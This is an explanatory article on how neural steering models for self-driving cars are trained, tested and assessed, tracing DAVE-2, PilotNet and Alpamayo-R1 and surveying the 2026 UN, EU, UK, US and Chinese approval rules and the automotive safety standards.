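# Safety assurance for learned steering models in commercial self-driving vehicles

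## How a neural network learns to steer from human drivers

A learned steering model is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's sensors into a steering command or a planned path. Its developers train it mainly on recordings of people driving. The network computes a steering command from a camera image, and a training program adjusts the network until its commands come close to what the human driver did at that moment. This method is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, plain copying of recorded actions, is called behaviour cloning.

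The consequences of a network's steering error depend on who is responsible for the driving. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, grades vehicles from 0 to 5. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) summarises this scale as running from basic assistance to cars that need no human. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. Systems at these two levels count as driver assistance, while those from Level 3 upwards perform the whole driving task and count as automated driving systems. A Level 3 car may still require a person to take over, but a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without help. Both work only inside an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for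 which the manufacturer designed them (motorways in dry weather, say, or the mapped streets of one city). Level 5 has no such limits. An attentive driver can correct a steering error in a Level 2 car, but the same error can cause a crash in a car whose only occupant is in the back seat.

Designs also differ in how they divide the work. In a modular design, separate programs pass results along a chain. Grigorescu and colleagues list perception and localisation, route planning, a short-range planner that chooses the next manoeuvre, and a controller that moves the car. Any of these may be a neural network or conventional code. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving command or path. In a modular design, engineers can check intermediate results, for example by comparing the detected lane line with the real one before it is used for steering. In an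 end-to-end model, that intermediate result may not exist in any readable form.

### DAVE-2, step by step

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, an end-to-end steering system that the chip maker NVIDIA built for public roads. DAVE-2 is small by present standards, which makes it a good example of how the method works.

The team drove a car with cameras behind the windscreen and recorded video together with the driver's steering, which they read from the car's internal data network. They stored the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. On a straight road the radius is infinite, which a computer handles badly, but 1/r is zero. The value is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Unlike a steering-wheel angle, a turning radius means the same thing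 in any car.

Good drivers seldom leave their lane, so their driving provides almost no examples of returning to it. A network trained only on such driving would slowly drift off the road. To prevent this, DAVE-2's engineers mounted three cameras side by side. The left camera records roughly what the centre camera would have recorded had the car strayed to the left, so the engineers paired its images with steering commands that would bring the car back within two seconds. They did the same for the right camera. For positions in between, and for a car pointing at an angle to the road, they warped the images in software, assuming that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground. They chose the size of these displacements at random, with a spread twice as wide as they had measured in human drivers. DAVE-2 therefore learned much of its steering from commands that engineers had calculated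 rather than from human driving.

By late March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They discarded footage of lane changes and turns, sampled the rest at ten frames per second, and included a higher proportion of curves than in the original recordings so that the network would not learn just to drive straight.

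The network has nine layers. One normalises the image, five convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and three fully connected layers combine those patterns into a single number, the proposed 1/r. It contains about 250,000 adjustable weights. During training a program compares the proposed number with the target and computes the mean squared error:

error = average over all images of (proposed 1/r − target 1/r)²

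An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly to reduce it. After training, the car needs only the centre camera, and the network produces a new command 30 times a second. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) ran the same network on a radio-controlled car with parts worth about 70 dollars.

Training optimises only that formula, which has no term for lanes, kerbs or other road users. It penalises a steering error of a given size equally beside an empty field and beside a cyclist. Minimising squared error also favours the average of the recorded commands. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in scenes the network cannot tell apart, the command with the lowest squared error steers towards the obstacle.

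### Testing what it learned

Engineers can test such a model in two basic ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its output with recorded human driving, and the next image is the one the human driver saw, whatever the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in simulation or on a road, so its actions change what it sees next. Only a closed-loop test can show small errors compounding as they move the car into positions where the view is unfamiliar to the model.

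NVIDIA's team built a closed-loop simulator out of recorded video. The program gave the network a frame, applied the resulting command to a mathematical model of the car, warped the next frame to match the car's new position, and repeated the cycle. When the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real takeover would cost six seconds, for the driver to grab the wheel, re-centre the car and switch the system on again, and defined a score:

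autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds count as 60 lost seconds, which gives an autonomy score of 90%. A car with this score needs a human to intervene once a minute on average.

On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The share was about 98% on a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands in New Jersey. The car also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without a takeover. If each takeover also counted as six seconds on the road, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. This was a striking result for a network trained on 72 hours of driving, but it provides very little evidence about a car with nobody at the wheel, and Bojarski and colleagues ended by calling for methods to verify the network's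 robustness.

### The line back to ALVINN

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built DAVE-2's direct ancestor, ALVINN, a network with a single hidden layer that steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which was trained on 1,200 artificial road images instead of a human driver's example. It followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The paper already notes that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features", a property that makes these systems both attractive and hard to check. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from about five minutes of a person driving at walking pace. The software turned each camera image into 15 by shifting it sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected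 the steering to match. DAVE-2 uses a later form of this technique to learn recovery. Between the two systems came DAVE, a radio-controlled car funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, which covered about 20 metres between crashes in difficult surroundings. DAVE already used convolutional layers, which ALVINN had lacked. NVIDIA mostly added scale, with more recordings, faster computers and a deeper network.

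### From a steering angle to a planned path

NVIDIA continued developing DAVE-2 under the name PilotNet. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explained why the network no longer outputs a steering angle. The same angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on their geometry, the road surface and its sideways slope. A single angle also doesn't show where the car will be heading a few seconds later, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. The newer network outputs a path in three dimensions, and an independent controller steers the car along it. The network had never controlled speed; in the early road tests, the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control did. By 2020 PilotNet averaged about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, up from about 10 km early on, excluding places where highways split or merge.

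The same team found a problem that is relevant to any claim based on simulation. In mid-2019, PilotNet's simulator scores kept rising while the real car became less stable. The team got a clue from networks that had learned only to stay in lane but performed perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human in the recording had changed lanes. Warping an image distorts objects above the ground, such as lampposts, and the networks were using these distortions instead of the road to judge their position. To measure the effect, the team drove the same parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and replayed both recordings. A sound network would follow the same path in both replays, but networks trained on human paths often reproduced more than 50% of the human's offset. The figure fell below 5% when the team trained the networks to follow the lane centre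 marked by human labellers instead of the path the human drove.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 add

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a recent design in detail. NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, compared with 72 hours for DAVE-2. The model uses two of the recording cars' seven cameras, both facing forwards, one wide-angle and one telephoto. NVIDIA trained versions with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The model outputs a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, as a series of accelerations and curvatures. Curvature is the same quantity as DAVE-2's 1/r, but this model plans about six seconds of it at once and also controls speed. It can also generate several different paths for one scene, which avoids the averaging that occurs when a model is trained with squared error to predict a single number.

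Before generating a path, the model generates a short text that states a driving decision and its causes, for instance that the car is slowing because of a stop sign and a vehicle already in the junction. NVIDIA trained it to do this on 700,000 video segments that people or other AI models had annotated with such explanations. The text may not reflect what actually determined the path.

Training now continues beyond imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Alpamayo-R1 produces several answers to the same scene, each with an explanation and a path, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A larger AI model grades the explanation, and a simple rule checks whether the manoeuvre it describes matches the path. A third score is based on the path's distance from the human driver's path, any collision, and jerkiness.

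On difficult scenes, NVIDIA reported an open-loop error of 0.87 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without the explanations. That figure uses the best of six proposed paths, but a car can drive only one. In closed-loop simulation, the rate of leaving the road fell by 35% and the rate of close encounters by 25%. The test set was 75 scenes of 20 seconds each. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in 2026. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) cites its model card.

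Waymo, the robotaxi company, has moved in a similar direction but kept more structure around the network. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presented EMMA, a Waymo research model that builds on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the whole system as three parts that share one underlying model: a Driver, a closed-loop Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that looks for its weaknesses. Sharing a model is efficient, but the Simulator and Critic could have the same blind spots as the Driver and fail to expose them. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving, with artificial camera and lidar images.

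In August, Waymo (2026) argued against pure end-to-end models, which turn raw pixels directly into steering commands, because it is hard to tell how they reach decisions. Its own cars use a separate AI-based layer to check every path the Waymo Driver proposes. Waymo has an interest in making this argument, and one of its vice presidents made the same criticism of competitors in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But NVIDIA, which has the opposite interest, had reached much the same view of PilotNet in 2020, when it recommended using the model as one component alongside additional sensors and maps. In 2025 it still called end-to-end models fragile in rare, dangerous situations.

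### No written rule to check

Conventional vehicle software starts from a written requirement. For example, an engineer may specify that the car must steer back when a wheel comes within 20 centimetres of the lane line and the indicator is off. A reviewer can then find the code that implements this requirement and check that it does so correctly.

DAVE-2's team defined staying in lane only implicitly, through the frames they selected, the corrections they calculated and what a number of drivers did over 72 hours. Bojarski and colleagues found no clean break between the layers that recognise the road and those that steer, so a reviewer has no particular place in the finished network to look for this definition. The examples alone do not determine how a network will steer, because many different networks can fit the same recordings equally well but steer differently on a road the recordings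 do not cover. For example, the PilotNet networks that steered by distorted lampposts fitted their data very well.

NVIDIA defended learned steering on the grounds that nobody can write the rules by hand. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues argued that hand-written rules would cope with the fresh surface of a bridge near their office but probably fail 50 metres further on, where repair crews had repeatedly patched the paving. PilotNet, they reported, also drove reasonably well on a snow-covered road. They concluded that achieving high performance means giving up detailed explanation. They drew on experience and did not test a rule-based system on either road, but the difficulty of writing the rules is hard to dispute, because people cannot spell out how they recognise a road under snow.

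Recent training methods reintroduce a few written requirements. Alpamayo-R1's scoring explicitly penalises collisions, and the people who labelled its explanations removed examples of illegal and unsafe driving. But a penalty in training only makes bad paths less likely and does not limit what the finished model can output. A reviewer can still check every calculation in the code that runs the network and confirm that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, but this does not show whether that arithmetic keeps the car in its lane.

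## What approval rules require of a learned driving system

A learned steering model has no written rule for lane keeping that a manufacturer could show an approval authority, so the law has to require other evidence. The approval rules that governments adopted in 2026 require a manufacturer to argue that the vehicle as a whole drives safely and to show that its own organisation manages safety properly. They mostly let the manufacturer choose what kind of software does the steering.

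Countries differ on when regulators check compliance. Under type approval, which the EU and Japan use, an authority decides before sale whether a vehicle type meets the rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal authorities act afterwards if they find a defect. Governments that wanted common requirements for automated driving systems therefore needed a separate legal text for each approach.

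### Two UN texts

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29. In June 2026 the forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The texts have aligned technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

R185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply a regulation under that agreement are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it works as a template for national law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the draft to public comment in January 2026.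 After a vote, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives WP.29 the reason in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Twelve parties voted for GTR 26 on 24 June, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The vote placed no legal duty on carmakers, because that requires a national law.

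R185 will bind more directly, but it was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. A country may accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which does not fit this timetable.

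The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. When one country grants an approval, other countries will ordinarily accept it. R185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities, and in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether these also apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If one authority accepts a weak argument about a learned steering model, authorities elsewhere may have neither the duty nor the skills to notice.

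### What a manufacturer has to show

Both texts rest on the principle that the system must pose no unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded driving, so even a network that does this perfectly could fall short of this standard if the recorded drivers cut corners or let the car drift. The manufacturer therefore needs an independent account of what a competent and careful driver would do. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on Level 3 lane-keeping, gives an example of a driver who notices a car cutting in, reacts after a short delay and brakes. (A car using such a system does drive itself, although Inside Global Tech counts the regulation among the rules for driver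 assistance.) This driver never steers around anything, so the example is of little help in judging a steering decision.

R185 leaves the choice of comparison largely to the manufacturer. In July 2026, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposed wording that treats the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and could combine several approaches, none of which would be preferred in advance. This flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both motorway lorries and city taxis in dozens of countries. But two manufacturers with similar steering models could set themselves different standards, and the authority would have to notice if one was too low.

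The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning a set of processes for managing safety from design to the end of use, and must have these processes audited. The audit examines the organisation that built the steering model, and the model itself only indirectly. How much it reveals depends on whether auditors check that a process works or only that it exists. Two proposals for the official guidance, put forward in July 2026, leaned towards checking only that processes exist. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UNECE working papers, describes one that replaces the expectation that staff competence be actively developed through structured training with a check that training plans exist and are up to date. The other deletes "effective" from "effective communication channels".

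The safety case brings the results together in a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold for every vehicle. In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-fail criteria. Under R185, the approval authority reviews the safety case, while countries using GTR 26 may appoint another assessor.

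A manufacturer might claim that a car with a learned steering model does not leave its lane unintentionally on dry motorways. It could support this claim with a million kilometres of simulated driving, an analysis of which curves and lane markings the training recordings contain, or both. The UN approach requires enough evidence to support the claim and generally lets the manufacturer choose the form of that evidence. The authority can reject the argument as insufficient, but it has to know enough about learned models to see what is missing.

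### Testing, handover and reports from the road

Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads, an approach that the summary of GTR 26 in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) calls multi-pillar validation. They must also show that their simulators are credible. Each setting makes up for a weakness of the others. Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times, a track shows how a real car responds to a steering command, and public roads produce situations that no engineer thought of. Regulators audit the manufacturer's list of scenarios to see whether it covers the reasonably foreseeable ones.

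The drafters described the world outside the car in detail. An annex covers the behaviour of animals as thoroughly as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation that speaks for animals, proposed including animals in the definition of a road user. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts deferred the question to their July meeting. Tests built from such lists can show whether a car steered around a dog, but not whether the network reacted to the dog or to something that usually accompanies dogs in its recordings. If it reacted to the accompanying feature, the car may not steer around a dog that appears without it.

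The regulation's provisions on testing are also unfinished. In October 2026 the European Commission listed the testing of a safety case's suitability among the items that need further consideration. Britain found requirements in the text with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. It asked whether the section on assessment should be kept, shortened or removed. Until the parties settle this, a manufacturer may have to meet a requirement that has no defined method of assessment.

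A Level 3 car also has to give the steering back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed clearer rules for this handover. The system would keep safe control until the handover is complete, reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and increase them again if the vehicle begins to respond unsafely. The person and the system would share the steering for a few seconds. Recordings of ordinary driving contain no examples of this shared control, so a manufacturer would probably have to design and test it separately from the learned steering model.

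After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report significant safety events to the authorities and equip each vehicle with a data recorder. Crashes are rare, so the Commission has studied indicators that could give earlier warning. It used an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and scored how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both indicators are useful for speed control, but they work only when there is another object to hit. A car drifting towards the verge of an empty road would look safe on both, so monitoring a steering model also requires indicators such as distance from the lane edge.

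### Where the UN texts touch learned components

NHTSA's notice groups the draft GTR's contents under six headings: the driving task, interaction with users, the manufacturer's management system, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after sale. Neither training data nor explanations of a model's decisions has its own heading. Either could still be part of the safety case if the manufacturer relies on it or the authority insists on it.

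The draft rules contained a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations for vehicle suppliers and manufacturers, filed *ADS* (2025) to clarify it. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, had gone further three months earlier with its *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which raised the assessment of datasets with the experts drafting the rules.

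Any official guidance on these matters will carry limited weight. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the May 2026 draft, gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations. The experts sent a later version to WP.29 for its November session and planned for adoption in March 2027. R185 may already apply by then.

Approval becomes more complicated when one company trains the model and another builds the car. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, as authorities do with tyres or headlamps. Suppliers could then avoid a new assessment for every vehicle type. Britain's paper also warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility might become unclear. Both risks seem greater for a learned steering model than for a headlamp, because the supplier may hold the training recordings while the carmaker decides which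 camera to fit and how high to mount it.

### The European Union

The EU had its own rules before R185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how national authorities approve the driving system of fully automated vehicles. The EU allowed such vehicles only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting that limit for one use case, automated valet parking, where a car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

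The parking rules are a detailed example of regulating a car's behaviour. The car must plan a suitable path through tight bends, ramps and merging points, and avoid colliding with any road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in its way. Testers place an object behind a curve, or within a metre of where a downward ramp reaches its constant slope, and check whether the car stops. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may ask for further scenarios. These performance requirements apply equally to a neural network and to hand-written code.

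Many of the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies what that is. Read literally, this definition means the tests use an object that the system can already detect, so a network that misses small children would be tested with a larger dummy. An authority can prevent this through its own criteria, provided it asks why the manufacturer chose that size.

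The amended EU regulation distinguishes operational functions, such as the small steering changes that hold a lane position, from tactical functions, such as deciding to overtake. In a modular design, an assessor may be able to examine these separately. An end-to-end model performs both in one calculation, so the distinction still describes the car's behavior but no longer matches separate parts that an assessor can inspect.

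The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts vehicle systems covered by EU type-approval law from most of its direct obligations. Instead, it requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components. Under those requirements, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The requirements also cover documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

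The AI Act's data requirements are therefore not automatically conditions for selling a car. Whether they become conditions depends on what the Commission later puts into vehicle law, and a duty to take a requirement into account is weaker than a duty to apply it. The parking amendment gives little indication of what the Commission will do. It dates from March 2026, before the duty to take the requirements into account began to apply, and its recitals mention market-ready parking systems and alignment with the UN rules but not the AI Act.

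### Supervised systems

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers systems that a human driver supervises. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist but never replace the driver, who therefore remains responsible for the vehicle. Approval relies on that supervision, so the manufacturer has to keep the driver engaged and make the system's limits clear, but does not have to show that the car can handle every reasonably expected situation alone.

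A system's legal category depends on its role, not its technology. The same learned steering model could be approved under R171 for use while a driver supervises it, but need very different evidence for approval under R185 for use without supervision. A good record under supervision is weak evidence for the second approval because it depends partly on drivers correcting the model's errors in time.

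### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same safety standard as the UN. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Secretary of State authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act leaves detailed evidence requirements to regulations and guidance, so any requirement to show training data would have to come from those. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

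The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems was in force, although general vehicle standards apply. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, and states set conditions for using driverless vehicles on their roads. At the end of July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket on new voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case, the management system, advanced testing methods and work zones. None of the proposed chapter titles mentions machine learning or training data.

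China has set a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles. The government published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told UNECE that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. Under one of these provisions, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Ordinary driving includes few emergency stops of this kind, so a manufacturer may need to train the steering model on special data or use a separate program for the manoeuvre.

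| Rule | Who assesses | When | Training data and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | National approval authority | Before sale, with reports afterwards | No heading of their own in NHTSA's outline of the parallel GTR; may form part of the safety case |
| GTR 26 | An assessor under national law | As national law provides | As for R185 |
| EU 2022/1426 and 2026/481 | National authority or its technical service | Before sale | Performance requirements for parking mention neither; later rules must take the AI Act into account |
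| UN R171 | National approval authority | Before sale | Neither is central, because the driver supervises |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Secretary of State for Transport | Before use as a self-driving vehicle, and during use | Left to regulations and guidance |
| United States | Manufacturer; NHTSA investigates defects | Mostly after sale | No federal duty to submit either before sale |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Before sale, for new types from July 2027 | GlobalAutoRegs' summary mentions neither |

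### Should end-to-end systems have their own rules?

Japan put this question to the drafting group at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. In its paper, Japan said that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. It also raised concerns that outsiders can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

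Reproducibility is a practical problem in recent designs. Alpamayo-R1, for example, can generate several different paths for the same scene. An investigator who feeds the recorded images back into such a model may not get the path the car took unless the car also stored the random values the model used.

Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions, and only then consider amendments. The group had already put end-to-end AI on its list of work for the coming years. However, its new terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals, and a rule for one type of software would fit badly with that. A rule would also take time, with intermediate drafts expected by January 2028 and final ones due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers will probably seek their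 first approvals under R185 as it stands.

The Netherlands proposed a different solution later in October. It would require manufacturers to run an AI management system alongside those they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover data handling, model development, validation, changes and monitoring in use. An authority would audit these processes, and manufacturers would not need product-specific AI tests or a new approval each time they updated a model.

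This would give auditors a clear reason to ask where training recordings came from and who checked them, but it would not by itself show whether the recordings contain enough wet, unlit bends. The part about updates is more contentious. Under a WP.29 text on AI, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model is a new version that requires fresh validation and assessment as well as a controlled update. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer repeats that work under an audited process, but then the company decides whether its retrained model still steers safely. Manufacturers may also dislike a fourth management system. Their associations complained in September that another proposal would lead to double or triple approvals of the systems they already have.

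WP.29 has meanwhile tried to identify the risks of AI. According to UNECE, a 2023 draft resolution recommended that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly change certified functions without recertification. In 2026 a group of experts began a catalogue of risks. The April version listed 23, including black-box behaviour, poisoned training data and distribution shift, which occurs when the roads a car meets differ from those in its training data. The manufacturers' and suppliers' associations submitted a list of 14. Britain wanted to add six organisational risks, such as a lack of independence between those who develop a model and those who verify it. GlobalAutoRegs reports these papers and a consolidated draft, which noted that existing rules may need evaluation because AI has particular needs for testing and updating.

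UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which reached WP.29 in June, lists seven risks that affect the whole life of a system, including poor documentation and the gradual decay of safety processes, and further risks for each stage. It pairs them with illustrative practices from engineering standards and research, none of which are mandatory. An approval authority could still use the list to question a safety case, for example by asking what the manufacturer did about distribution shift and requesting the evidence.

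### Behaviour or mechanism

Industry prefers to keep the rules as they are. When WP.29 adopted the two UN texts, the manufacturers' and suppliers' associations welcomed the safety-case approach, saying it combines high levels of safety with flexibility for innovation. They have an obvious interest in flexibility, but AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, also supported performance-based over prescriptive requirements in its comments to NHTSA.

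In a 2026 article, Eriksson made the opposing criticism that the EU's rules test a vehicle's overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms that produce it. The parking requirements support this, because an assessor can establish that a car stopped for an object behind a curve without learning what in the image made it stop.

There are good reasons for the EU's choice. Crashes harm people, so an opaque steering model that stays on the road is better than a well-explained one that leaves it. Rules about mechanisms also become outdated quickly. NVIDIA changed the form of its models' output twice between 2016 and 2025, and a regulation written for the first version would have needed rewriting each time. If the law required explanations before anyone could check whether they were faithful, manufacturers might train their models to produce convincing ones, faithful or not.

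A driving test, which is how people are licensed, is weaker evidence about a neural network than about a person. An examiner can assume that a learner who stops for one cyclist understands what cyclists are, but can't assume this of a network. NVIDIA's engineers saw the first signs that something was wrong with PilotNet by watching the car, but they needed an experiment on what the network was responding to before they knew what to fix. Tests of behaviour can support conclusions about the situations they cover. In other situations, the manufacturer needs some reason to think that the model will go on steering in the same way, which has to come from the training data, the model's internal mechanism or some independent limit on the steering.

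A safety case can include all of these, so Eriksson's criticism applies more to the EU's scenario tests than to the UN approach as a whole. Technology neutrality also allows stricter demands. Regulators could require any automated driving system, whatever its design, to reproduce a recorded steering decision on request, or require any manufacturer to show that its development evidence covers the roads where the car will drive. Conventional code would usually meet the first requirement easily, while the manufacturer of an end-to-end model would have to do considerably more work. Such requirements would address one of Japan's concerns without mentioning neural networks.

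## Building a safety case for a learned steering model

Nobody can test the claim "this car drives safely" without knowing on which roads, in what weather and compared with what. Engineers usually take "safe" to mean free from unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The law gives little help in deciding what is unreasonable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, examined UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles and found that neither defines safety or risk, only unreasonable risk, by comparison with a competent and careful driver.

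A safety case breaks this general aim into claims narrow enough for evidence to support or refute. Its writers start with the broadest claim and keep splitting it into sub-claims until each one rests on something an assessor can examine, such as a test report. They also state the conditions under which each claim holds and the assumptions behind it. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, arguments and evidence. An assessor can quickly spot a claim in the tree that has no evidence under it, but will find it much harder to notice a claim that nobody thought to include.

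### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. The manufacturer lists the hazards, such as a sudden unwanted steering movement at motorway speed, and rates each by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily someone could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. ISO 26262 remains the right standard for the ordinary faults that can affect a learned steering model, such as a failed camera, a memory error that corrupts one of the network's weights, or a bug in the program that runs the network.

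The standard's approach to software fits the trained network itself poorly because it assumes that people write requirements, divide them among small units of code, and test each unit against its requirement. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight, so a reviewer has nothing to trace the weight back to, and when a test fails, engineers have no faulty line to correct. The usual measures of thorough testing are also uninformative. Engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute, but nearly every line that computes the network's output runs for each camera image, so coverage approaches 100% after a single image.

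Philip Koopman, an American specialist in vehicle safety, has said that machine learning breaks the "Vee", the V-shaped diagram that pairs each step of specification and design with a matching test. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the problem comes from the open road, because nobody can list in advance every situation a car will meet, even if its program is written by hand. They are right about the specification of the whole car. But a reviewer can, at least in principle, work out from hand-written code what the car will do in a situation the programmers forgot, and cannot work this out from a network's weights.

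ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken. It attributes them to insufficiencies in the specification (the engineers never said what the car should do) or in performance (the system isn't good enough at what they specified). A triggering condition is the feature of a scene that exposes such an insufficiency. For example, on a wet road at dusk, a line of bitumen over a repaired crack might shine more brightly than the lane paint, and the steering model might follow the bitumen even though the camera and computer are working as designed. Under ISO 21448, developers search for such conditions, improve the system or restrict where it may drive, and then argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough.

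That last argument is the most difficult. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the remaining risk, and that a complex system will inevitably have some unknown triggering conditions. They conclude that a car must also be designed to cope with what its engineers did not foresee, which searching for more triggering conditions cannot achieve.

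ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) tailors ISO 26262 to cover AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover AI insufficiencies. It has separate chapters on datasets, testing and measures during operation. Because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, the standard provides principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project rather than detailed requirements for every product. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), an AI component's requirements should be based partly on a definition of its possible inputs and on weaknesses found in operation.

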